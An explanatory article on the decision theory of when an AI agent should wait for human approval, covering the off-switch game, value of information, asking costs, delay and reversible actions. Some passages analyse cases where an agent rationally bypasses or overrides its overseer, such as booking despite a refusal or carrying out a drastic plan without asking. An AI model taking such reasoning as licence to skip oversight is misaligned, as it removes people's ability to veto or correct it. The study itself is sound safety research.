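# When an AI agent should wait for human approval: the cost, delay and accuracy of oversight

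## Acting, asking or stopping

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as booking travel, buying supplies or changing files on a computer. Many agents can act without supervision, but their designers can also require human approval, which means the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to accept or reject it. Approval can prevent mistakes, but it takes effort and delays the agent, and the person sometimes makes the wrong decision. Designers can use decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, to work out when approval is worth the wait.

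Suppose an assistant program named Rob has found an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, and has the booking ready to send. Rob has described it to her in a message, but she has not yet replied. Rob can book now, drop the plan, or choose deference, which means waiting for Alice's decision and following it.

### What an answer is worth

These options can be compared on a common scale called utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person concerned, counting everything she cares about. If making no booking counts as zero, a hotel Alice would be glad of has positive utility and one she would regret has negative utility. Rob has only a belief about the utility of the hotel it has found, meaning a probability for each value that utility might have.

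The expected value of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave in 1931. A photographer is deciding whether to travel on Sunday to a country town, where he can take his pictures only in fine weather. He weights the gain from a fine day and the loss from a wet one by their probabilities, and compares the total with what he would get by staying at home.

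The example of Rob and Alice comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats his numbers. Rob thinks Alice's utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60. Booking therefore has an expected value of 10, the midpoint, and dropping the plan has a value of 0, so an agent with only those two options would book. Rob can also ask Alice first. There is a 0.6 probability that she would like the hotel, with an average utility of 30 in those cases, and a 0.4 probability that she would dislike it and say no, which gives 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

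The difference between 18 and 10 is the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do by deciding after it gets an answer instead of before. The gain of 8 comes entirely from avoiding bookings that Alice would have regretted.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a general model of this choice. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The paper examines whether a machine that is unsure of its goal would behave differently.

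The game has two players, a human and a robot, and one possible action. The action has utility U for the human. The human knows U; the robot has only a belief about it, but its aim is to make the human's utility as high as possible. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which yields zero. The payoffs, which the two players share, are these:

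| Robot's move | If the human would press the off switch | If the human would let the action go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's decision changes the outcome only in the top row. For a single action, pressing the switch has the same effect as rejecting a proposal, so the game covers Alice's message as well as a literal off switch.

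Let π(U) stand for the human's chance of approving an action of utility U, and let E stand for the expected value under the robot's belief. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], since an approved action yields U and a rejected one yields nothing. Without waiting, the robot would take the better of acting, worth E[U], and stopping, worth 0. The incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

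When Δ is positive, the robot does best to wait.

The robot gains by waiting only if π is linked to U, so that a rejection is evidence that the action was bad. If the human approved by tossing a coin, or if lightning sometimes struck the robot before it could act, the action would go ahead with some fixed probability p, whatever it was worth. Waiting would then be worth p × E[U], which can never exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that a robot never gains by waiting if it treats the human as one more random event in its surroundings.

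Their first theorem covers a rational human, meaning one who approves exactly when U is zero or more. Asking carries no penalty in the game, and the human answers immediately. The proof only requires checking each possible value of U.

1. If U is zero or positive, the human approves. Waiting yields U, which equals what acting would yield and is at least as good as stopping.
2. If U is negative, the human rejects. Waiting yields 0, which is better than acting and equal to stopping.
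3. So whatever U turns out to be, waiting yields at least as much as acting and at least as much as stopping. An average over cases keeps that order, and Δ cannot be negative.

The same two cases give the size of the incentive. Waiting beats acting only when the action is bad, and then by the loss it avoids. It beats stopping only when the action is good, and then by the gain it secures. The robot's best alternative is whichever of the two is closer, so

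Δ = min{ P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] }

where P is a probability and the bar means "in the cases where". Both terms are positive as long as the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Waiting is then strictly better than either alternative. If the robot rules out one of the two, Δ is zero and waiting merely ties.

A highly confident agent should still ask, but it gains little by doing so. In a second version of the hotel example, from Neth, Rob thinks any utility between −10 and 90 is equally likely, so he is 90% sure that Alice will like the place. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should ask, for an expected gain of half a point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the same pattern for bell-shaped beliefs. The robot's incentive to ask grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the action's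 expected value moves away from zero in either direction. Any small disadvantage of asking that the model leaves out could therefore make acting the better choice for a confident agent.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original off-switch analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting and asking over many steps, and the original game is the one-step special case.

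### Why free information cannot hurt

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to an older theorem about evidence. Its best-known proof is in a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, who was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a bet on a racehorse. The probability of a win given one fact about the jockey may differ from the probability given many facts about the race, and each may be correct relative to its evidence. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. Good replied that a person who can look at more evidence for free before choosing expects to do at least as well as one who chooses now. Torsell traces the idea back through the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 and Hosiasson in 1931 to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

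The proof is short. Without the evidence, the agent has to pick one option and live with it whatever the evidence would have shown. With the evidence, it can pick the best option for each possible finding, and nothing stops it from picking the same one every time. In symbols, for findings e and options a:

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × E[U(a) | e]

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximize total income can do at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state separately as by imposing a single regime on the whole country. The gain from learning more is zero when every finding would lead to the same choice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that it is also zero when the agent is already certain what it will find.

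The statistician David Blackwell had asked the more general question of when one source of information is better than another. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) adopts a definition in which one experiment is more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, any expected losses achievable with the second are also achievable with the first. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the second experiment is a garbled copy of the first, meaning that adding random noise to the first result would reproduce the second. For problems with only two possible states of the world, he also proved the converse. Kosenko (2021) calls the equivalence that grew out of this work a bedrock contribution. Good's theorem corresponds to the extreme case in which the second source gives no answer, because anyone can ignore an answer they receive. A perfect overseer is likewise at least as useful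 as an unreliable one whose answers are the perfect answers with noise added.

These results hold only under certain conditions. Looking must be free of every cost, including the money, time and lost opportunities that Ahmed and Salow list. It must also leave the world and the available options unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a breach of this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says he is, because he lit it a little while ago to check. Asking Alice could also breach the condition because, as Neth notes, Rob's proposal might itself change what she wants.

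Other conditions concern the agent, which has to maximize expected utility. It has to be certain that it will update by conditionalization (replacing its old probabilities with the ones it already assigned on the supposition that the finding was true) and then choose the best option by the new probabilities. It also has to be able to tell which finding it received. Ahmed and Salow use an unmarked clock, whose hand points in one of 60 directions, to show what can go wrong when an agent cannot tell. A glance narrows the position down to the true direction and its two neighbours, but the viewer cannot tell exactly which three these are. If the true position is odd, two of the three candidates are even, so the glance favours "even", and vice versa. Someone who looks before betting on odd or even will reliably back the wrong side and knows this in advance, so they do better not to look.

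### Agents that would refuse to ask

Neth, a philosopher, argues that conditions like these are too strong for the theorem to guarantee anything about real AI agents. One reason is that designers might want agents that, like many people, give bad outcomes more weight than expected utility allows. Such agents can have reason to turn down free information.

*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) illustrates this with a raffle. An agent holds one of 100 tickets and does not know its number. The safe option pays $1,000 on any ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. Expected utility favours the risky option, which averages $1,090. But an agent that follows the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the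 chance of getting at least that improvement. It values the risky option at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1, which is less than the guaranteed $1,000, so it chooses the safe option.

Now someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is not, the two options pay the same. If it is, the risky option offers a 10 in 11 chance of $2,000, which the agent would value at about 1,653, so it would switch to that option. Accepting the information therefore amounts to taking the risky option. The agent declines because it currently values that option at 990.1 and staying ignorant at 1,000.

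Doubt about one's own reasoning has a similar effect. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that an agent unsure whether it will update correctly can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant evidence. In an extreme case that Skyrms borrows from *Star Trek*, a prisoner expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, so he has good reason not to look. AI agents have a more ordinary reason for doubt, since exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general. Neth thinks a sufficiently advanced agent would realize that its updating might fail.

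One reply is that nobody should build agents like these. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but sees a real drawback, since people who are sensitive to risk may want their agents to be sensitive to it too. Another reply is to have the agent settle on a plan beforehand and stick to it, which is called resolute choice. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that the theorem holds again for such an agent. For example, an agent that has resolved to play safe whatever it hears loses nothing by listening. They find this result somewhat trivial.

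A better reply comes from the off-switch game, at least for a perfect overseer. The proof of the first theorem showed that waiting is at least as good as the alternatives in every case, so an agent that gives extra weight to the worst cases will still rank waiting at least as high, as an expected-utility maximizer does. The agent also doesn't need to update its beliefs correctly if the human's yes or no takes effect automatically. Risk aversion can make an agent avoid a question only when the answer leaves some doubt about whether the action is good, as the raffle tip does.

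Neth's other objection is more damaging because it needs no unusual decision theory. Good's theorem applies to an agent that learns Alice's answer and can still act as it likes, whereas an agent that defers gives up the option of booking after she says no. This makes no difference if her answers are perfect, but Neth supposes that Alice's reply sometimes fails to match what she really prefers, perhaps because the line is noisy or because she is deceiving herself. In the version where Rob is 90% confident, booking outright is better than deferring once the error rate exceeds roughly 1.2%. Hearing her answer first would still do no harm if Rob were free to ignore it, but at an error rate of 2% Rob would book whatever she said.

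Neth argues that, even if Alice is unreliable, Rob is right to do so only if his starting belief is sensible. Designers turned to uncertain agents because they could not write down human preferences correctly, and they have no obvious way to write down the correct starting belief either. Neth uses another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A confident agent that allows for some error in the human's answer might carry out this plan without asking. The first theorem therefore gives an agent a sound reason to wait for a reliable answer, but it does not guarantee that the agent will wait for an unreliable one.

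### The running example

In a simpler example than the hotel, an agent is about to delete a folder of files that look unused. With probability 0.9, the deletion is harmless and saves some trouble, which is worth +1. With probability 0.1, somebody needed the files, and the result is worth −5. Stopping is worth 0. Value loses 5% for each hour of delay, so nothing is lost if the answer is instant. These numbers are invented, and the results below are calculated from them.

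Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. A perfect and instant overseer approves the good deletions and rejects the bad ones, so asking is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The overseer's answer is therefore worth 0.5, the expected loss it prevents. More generally, if p is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 6p − 5 and asking is worth p.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Stopping | Asking | Value of the answer |
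|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5/6 (about 0.833) | 0 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.994 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.005 |

The overseer's answer is worth most at a belief of 5/6, where the agent is indifferent between acting and stopping. The ask region is the set of beliefs at which asking beats both. If the answer is free and perfect, the region includes every belief short of certainty, but the advantage of asking is tiny near the upper edge. A risk-averse agent still has an ask region here. At a belief of 0.9, an agent that squares probabilities as in the raffle values acting at −5 + 0.9² × 6 = −0.14, so it would stop if it had no overseer. A perfect answer is worth 0.81 to this agent, more than to the ordinary agent.

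The figure of 0.5 depends on six assumptions.

- Asking costs nothing. The person spends no effort on the question, and the interruption does no harm to her other work.
- The answer arrives at once, before the action has lost any of its value.
- The answer is never wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a human who makes random errors. Even a rational human can lack information that the agent has: in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a computer's owner knows which operating system is running while the agent knows which systems its code will work on, and the best joint strategy has the agent sometimes act without deferring.
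- The agent asks one question, about one action, and has no other way to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with another source might disable its off switch, learn from that source and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this among the conditions on which the result depends, beside calibrated uncertainty and an informative human.
- The person is attentive, and examines each proposal as carefully as if it were the only one.
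- The agent and the person share the same aims. The agent's utilities are the person's own, with no mistake in how the designers specified them, and its 0.9 really does mean nine times in ten.

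## The price of a question and the cost of waiting for the answer

In the deletion example, asking was better than acting whenever the agent was less than certain, but only because answering took the person no effort and the answer arrived at once. In practice, she has to stop her own work, find out what the agent wants to do and decide whether to allow it, and the plan may lose value while the agent waits.

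### What a question costs

The asking cost, c, is the effort and interruption that one question imposes on the person. It is measured in the same units as the action's value, and the agent incurs it when it sends the question, whatever the answer. Researchers who build agents on large language models account for questions in much the same way. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats the decision to ask partway through a task as a value-of-information problem, in which interruption and latency count against asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built agents that weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it demands of the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, these agents matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility when the asking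 cost was high.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the cost of notifying the person from the cost of the time she spends answering. In that model, an agent that finds the information itself can withdraw its question and incur only the notification cost. The agent in the deletion example can't withdraw its question, so c covers both costs.

If the answer is perfect and instant, the agent should ask whenever the answer is worth at least c, the cost of asking. Suppose a question about the folder costs 0.1, a tenth of what a good deletion is worth. If the agent believes with probability 0.9 that the deletion is good, the answer is worth 0.5, so the agent asks and expects 0.8 after subtracting the cost. At 0.99, the answer is worth only 0.05, so the agent deletes the folder without asking. Below 0.1, the answer is worth less than it costs, and the agent drops the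 plan. With this cost, the ask region runs from 0.1 to 0.98.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make a question worth its fee. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent has to make a plan while a person holds some of the relevant facts. For each fact, an optimization program computes the regret that can result from leaving it unknown, meaning how far the plan could fall short of the best one. The benchmark includes control facts that don't change the best plan. An agent may be completely unsure about one of these, but asking about it would incur the fee c without improving the plan.

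### Adding the delay

Latency, τ, is the time between the question and the answer, and the delay factor δ = e^(−rτ) is the share of the action's value that remains after that time. In the example, r is 0.05 per hour, so a deletion keeps about 95% of its value after one hour and 67% after eight.

A perfect overseer's answer gives the agent the larger of U and 0, which on average is E[max(U, 0)]. This value arrives τ hours late, so δ multiplies it. The interruption comes at the start, so c counts in full. The alternative is still the better of acting now and stopping, so the agent should ask when

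δE[max(U, 0)] − c ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Delay shrinks only the good outcomes on the left-hand side, because a rejected action is worth 0 whenever the rejection comes.

When acting looks good, E[U] is positive and the right-hand side is simply E[U]. Moving c across, dividing by E[max(U, 0)] and taking logarithms gives the longest latency at which asking is still at least as good as acting:

τ* = (1/r) ln( E[max(U, 0)] / (E[U] + c) )

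In the deletion example, E[max(U, 0)] is 0.9 and E[U] is 0.4. If the question is free, the agent should wait up to 20 × ln(0.9/0.4), or about 16.2 hours. With a fee of 0.1, the limit falls to 20 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 11.8 hours. If the agent asks at five in the afternoon and expects an answer at nine the next morning, the 16-hour wait is just within the limit for a free question but over the limit for one with the fee.

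The limit depends heavily on how confident the agent is:

| Probability that the deletion is good | Longest wait, free question | Longest wait, fee of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 42.8 hours | 28.9 hours |
| 0.9 | 16.2 hours | 11.8 hours |
| 0.95 | 6.1 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 0.99 | 62 minutes | does not ask |
| 0.999 | 6 minutes | does not ask |

If the question is free, multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand leaves the longest worthwhile wait at 16.2 hours, because the loss from delay grows by the same factor. If there is a fee, it matters less as the stakes grow, so the limit rises towards 16.2 hours. The agent should wait longer when only the downside gets worse. If a bad deletion meant a loss of 8 instead of 5, acting would be worth only 0.1, and the agent should wait up to 43.9 hours for a free answer.

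The limit is also inversely proportional to r, so an agent that discounts half as fast should wait twice as long. Quah and Strulovici (2013) prove a much more general version of this in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*. In problems where the only choice is when to stop, including many models of search and experimentation, the more patient agent stops later, even if the payoffs before stopping are random. Their theorem requires that stopping never has a negative payoff. They cite earlier work showing that when ending a project brings a loss, a more patient agent may end it sooner. An impatient overseer or agent could likewise delay a decision to postpone an unavoidable loss.

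### When the agent would otherwise stop

If E[U] is zero or negative, an agent that could not ask would drop the plan, so an agent that can ask loses nothing by waiting. The right-hand side of the condition is then 0, and the left-hand side is never below 0 for a free question, however long the answer takes. At a belief of 0.5, a free answer that arrives after three days is still worth about 0.014.

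Delay therefore reduces deference only when the agent would act without asking. Unfortunately, this is also the only case in which skipping the question lets a bad action through. If an agent that would otherwise stop didn't ask, it might fail to delete files it should have deleted, but it would not destroy anyone's files.

A fee puts a limit on the wait even here, because the agent has to recover c from a benefit that shrinks with time. The limit is (1/r) ln(E[max(U, 0)]/c), which comes to 32.2 hours at a belief of 0.5 and a fee of 0.1. Latency then narrows the ask region from both ends:

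| Latency, with a fee of 0.1 | Stop if the belief is below | Act if the belief is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 1 hour | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 8 hours | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 24 hours | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 42.4 hours | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The two boundaries meet at 5/6, where an answer is worth most. If the overseer takes longer than 42.4 hours to answer, asking is not worth the fee, whatever the agent believes.

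### Four kinds of delay

So far, waiting has only meant a steady loss of value. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013) distinguishes several patterns that recur in decision-support systems. In some cases the loss grows continuously with delay. In others it stays small until a deadline and then becomes large, and the decision maker may not know when the deadline is. The paper also studies situations that get worse until somebody intervenes. How long an agent should wait depends on the pattern.

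Plain discounting, in which a benefit is worth less the later it comes, assumes that the agent could have acted at once, which is often untrue. Wang and colleagues model an agent that lacks a piece of information and can search old records for it, ask a person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. They prove that giving the agent more of this independent work can make it optimal to ask sooner. For example, a purchasing agent may not know how long a delivery time its manager will accept. It should ask immediately if it still has to work out what each offer costs, since it can do that while it waits, but check earlier orders first if it has nothing else to do. With one set of costs, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has the extra work, so a low number of questions is a poor measure of an agent's design. In the deletion example, if the agent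 had five hours of preparation to do before it could delete anything, waiting during those hours would delay nothing, so it could wait 21.2 hours for a free answer instead of 16.2.

An opportunity may also vanish, as when a hotel sells its last room. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant h, so the chance of losing the opportunity in any short interval is h times the interval's length. The chance that it still exists after τ hours is then e^(−hτ). Multiplying this by the ordinary discount gives e^(−(r+h)τ), so the agent can add the hazard rate to r. With a hazard of 5% an hour, the deletion agent's limit for a free question halves to 8.1 hours. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the same formula and credits it to Sozou. It adds that someone unsure of the hazard rate should average over the possible rates, which produces a curve that flattens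 with time. This happens because an opportunity that has survived for a day probably has a low hazard.

In the simplest case of a hard deadline, the action keeps its full value until the deadline and has none afterwards. If the deadline is in eight hours, an answer that takes seven hours is as good as an instant one, but an answer that takes nine is worthless. If the action also loses value steadily before the deadline, the agent should wait for τ* or until the deadline, whichever comes first.

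At worst, these delays can reduce a gain to nothing, but waiting while a situation deteriorates can cause a real loss. Horvitz and Seiver's examples include a patient bleeding into the abdomen after an injury, and a propellant failure on the Space Shuttle that overheats the exhaust until it destroys engine components. They measure the cost of delay as the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action later. This difference depends on what happens during the wait, which they call the default state of control. An hour's wait presumably does less harm if a paramedic is already giving the patient fluids.

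Suppose the deletion agent has to lock the folder until someone decides, and the lock does 0.02 of harm an hour to the owner's colleagues. A free question is then worth 0.9e^(−0.05τ) − 0.02τ, which drops below 0.4 after about 8.9 hours. An agent that would otherwise stop can also no longer wait indefinitely for a free answer. At a belief of 0.5, it should wait no more than about 13 hours. Matters are worse still for the bleeding patient, because something is already going wrong. Stopping leaves the injury untreated, so it is no longer worth 0, and designers can't assume that inaction is the safe choice.

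Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe this kind of cost in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. For over six months, their research group used a network of assistant programs called Electric Elves, whose tasks included telling colleagues whether a user would make it to a meeting. In an early version, a program that had learned to leave this decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The team then had the programs make the decision if the user hadn't answered within five minutes, and one of them wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

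### When the length of the wait is unknown

An agent can rarely predict exactly when a person will reply. If the wait is a random time T, the delay factor in the condition becomes E[e^(−rT)], the average share of value that remains after the wait. Putting the average wait into the formula for δ instead would be a mistake.

Suppose two overseers both take 25 hours on average to reply. One always takes exactly 25 hours, and the other replies either at once or after 50 hours, with equal probability. In the deletion example, a free question to the punctual overseer is worth 0.26, less than the 0.4 from acting. A free question to the erratic one is worth 0.49, so the agent should ask. The erratic overseer is better because value falls quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows, so a reply 25 hours early gains more than a reply 25 hours late loses. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021)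 notes that it is well known that a standard discounter prefers a reward at a random time to the same reward at the average time.

A common model of response times is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long the agent has already waited. If the mean wait is m, the average delay factor is 1/(1 + rm). The deletion agent should then tolerate a mean wait of up to 25 hours for a free answer, compared with 16.2 hours if the length of the wait is certain. With a fee of 0.1, the limit is 16 hours, compared with 11.8. In the extreme case where an overseer either replies immediately or never replies, the agent should ask her a free question as long as the chance of a reply is at least 4/9, even though the mean wait is infinite.

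People may not want an agent to gamble with their time like this. In *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) had people choose between prizes received on a certain date and prizes received on an uncertain one, and almost all of the subjects chose in ways that didn't fit the standard theory. According to *Monotone additive statistics*, only 2.9% of subjects took the uncertain date in all five choices, and only 12.4% always avoided it. An agent that uses expected discounted value may therefore accept erratic response times that the person it works for would dislike.

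Under a hard deadline, only the chance of a timely reply matters, not the average wait. The deletion agent needs that chance to be at least 4/9 if the question is free and at least 5/9 if the fee is 0.1. Suppose the deadline is in eight hours. An overseer who always takes ten hours never replies in time, while one whose wait is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten hours replies in time 55% of the time, which is enough if the question is free. If both took seven hours on average, the one with the fixed wait would be better, since she would never miss the deadline and the other would miss it about a third of the time.

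Scerri and colleagues built these calculations into their assistants. For each possible reply time, they subtracted the cost of waiting from the quality of the user's decision, then averaged the results over when the reply might come. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstations, an hour to answer one on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether they wanted to give a research presentation.

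They also worked out that an agent that has begun to wait should give up and decide for itself once the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. If the chance of a reply stays constant and the cost of waiting does not accelerate, that point never comes, because the expected remaining wait is the same after ten hours of silence as it was at the start. In practice, the chance of a reply may not stay constant. A long silence may mean that the user never saw the message, which is a reason to expect an even longer wait.

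Waiting for a reply can also weaken the case for acting without one. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) shows that as an action's benefit shrinks with delay, the probability needed to justify it rises. In the deletion example, suppose the benefit of tidying up fades but losing a needed folder stays just as bad. The agent then needs to be more than 83% sure that the folder is unneeded to delete it now, and more than 90% sure after 11.8 hours. If an agent that is 90% sure gives up on a reply after that point, it should keep the folder.

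### Greater certainty shortens the wait

The table of beliefs above changed two things at once, since a more confident agent also expected more from the deletion. A bell-curve belief separates them. Suppose the agent's best guess for U is always 1, but the standard deviation σ, which measures how spread out its belief is, can vary. Acting is then worth 1 whatever σ is, and a free, perfect and instant answer makes the agent's expected value

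E[max(U, 0)] = Φ(1/σ) + σφ(1/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. With r still at 0.05, the longest waits for a free answer are:

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is bad | Expected value with an instant answer | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 2.145 | 15.3 hours |
| 2 | 31% | 1.396 | 6.7 hours |
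| 1 | 16% | 1.083 | 1.6 hours |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.004 | 5 minutes |

Halving the agent's standard deviation from 2 to 1 cuts the time it will wait for an answer by about three quarters. As an assistant learns what its users like and becomes more certain, they have to answer faster to keep deference worthwhile, even if its best guess hasn't changed. The calculation uses the agent's own standard deviation, so an agent that is wrongly certain will wait just as briefly as one that has good grounds for its certainty.

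### Costs that add up over a long task

A fee of 0.1 is small compared with a possible loss of 5, but the fees add up because an agent may face the same choice hundreds of times. If an agent faces 100 separate deletions, each 99% likely to be good, the fees for asking about all of them total 10. If it never asks, it can expect to delete one folder that somebody needed, for an average loss of 5. Never asking therefore gives the better overall result.

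*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* is about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a family of games in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The off-switch game is a simple example. Freedman and Gleave examine what happens when a game lasts many rounds and each question takes the person's time and attention and makes the machine wait. People find long plans hard to judge, so a designer might have the machine ask only about small, simple steps, but the number of questions then grows in proportion to the number of steps. They imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be so annoying as to be practically useless. An optimal assistant would probably reject this approach, and would sometimes take an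 action of uncertain value without asking.

The way people use existing agents fits this argument. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Across the company's wider business traffic, humans had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It also notes that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence anyway, so the figures don't isolate the burden of asking for approval. *Claude's constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, lists excessive checking in on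 simple tasks among unhelpful behaviours.

Freedman and Gleave then ask whether an assistant that sometimes skips the question is still corrigible, which roughly means cooperating when people try to correct it or switch it off. In the off-switch game, they count a robot as corrigible if it gives the human a chance to stop it before it acts. An assistant that acts without asking fails this test, but it still values feedback and will shut off if told to. They suggest treating corrigibility as a spectrum and working out how much is enough to prevent catastrophes.

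In the comments on the post, Gleave goes further and doubts that strict corrigibility is attainable or even desirable. He would prefer an assistant that asks when it is uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is calibrated, to one that seeks approval for every minor action. Another commenter agrees that the goal lies somewhere between maximizing utility and constantly checking in, and that nobody has a good formulation of it, but doubts that a slightly modified CIRL agent is close to corrigible. People could correct such an agent's beliefs about what they want, but perhaps not its assumptions about how their behaviour reveals their wishes. The commenter also doubts that small steps are safe to judge one at a time, since a person asked to approve individual bits sent over the internet would have no idea what those bits did. One of the post's authors replies that the claim was only that some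 behaviours that break the strict definition, such as pausing for more information instead of shutting down, might belong to a reasonably safe class, whether or not CIRL agents always stay within it.

Part of this disagreement comes from using one word for both asking before acting and obeying an instruction to stop. The fees and delays in this section are a reason for the agent to ask less often, but they don't apply when Alice tells it to stop without being asked. If her judgement is reliable, the agent should stop. When the agent skips a question, however, the human can't veto an action she hasn't heard about, and in the example of 100 deletions she loses a folder as a result.

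## Acting first and being corrected later

Many computers keep deleted files for a while before erasing them, so the agent can also use the person's judgement after it acts. It can delete the folder now, tell her what it did, and let her restore the folder if somebody needed it.

### The same review, before or after

Suppose the reviewer is always right and takes τ hours, whether the agent sends a request before it acts or a report afterwards. Suppose also that U is the present value of a steady flow of benefit or harm. A harmless deletion saves a little trouble every hour, and a harmful one hampers people every hour that the folder is missing. A share 1 − δ of the value then arises before the review ends, and δ after it.

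Leaving aside the cost of the question, asking first is worth δE[max(U, 0)], as before. If the agent acts first, it earns (1 − δ)E[U] before the review, from good and bad actions together. The reviewer then keeps the good actions and undoes the bad ones. Undoing a bad action leaves a reversal loss, K, which is the damage that remains afterwards, such as the time spent restoring files. Acting first is therefore worth

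(1 − δ)E[U] + δE[max(U, 0)] − δP(U < 0)K

The middle term is the whole value of asking first, so acting first wins when

(1 − δ)E[U] > δP(U < 0)K

The left-hand side is what the agent gains by not waiting, and the right-hand side is the expected damage that nobody can undo. The term for the person's attention cancels out if both kinds of review take the same effort.

In the deletion example, E[U] is 0.4 and the chance of a bad deletion is 0.1. If δ is 0.8, which means a wait of about four and a half hours, the head start is worth 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the expected reversal loss is 0.08K. Acting first wins if K is below 1. If δ is 0.95, a wait of about an hour, the head start is worth only 0.02, and acting first wins only if K is below about 0.21. The limit also depends on the agent's confidence:

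| Probability that the deletion is good | Largest K for acting first, 1-hour review | 4.5-hour review | 8-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 3.50 | any |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | any | any |

"Any" appears where the limit exceeds 5, the full loss from a bad deletion. A reviewer would leave a deletion alone if undoing it would do more damage, so K never needs to be higher than 5. When K is exactly 5, a correction recovers nothing, and the formula gives the same 16.2-hour limit on waiting as it does for a free question about an irreversible deletion.

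When review is slow and the person can undo the action, the agent therefore has more reason to act first. If the person could undo it without any loss, an agent that expected the action to be good would have no reason to wait for approval. Waiting is worthwhile because some of the damage from a bad action is irreversible.

The assumption that damage accumulates steadily is important. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, most of the damage may happen at once, and correcting the mistake an hour later would undo little of it. But if nobody needed the folder until the end of the month, a bad deletion would do no harm before the review, and the limit on K for a one-hour review would rise from 0.21 to 0.47.

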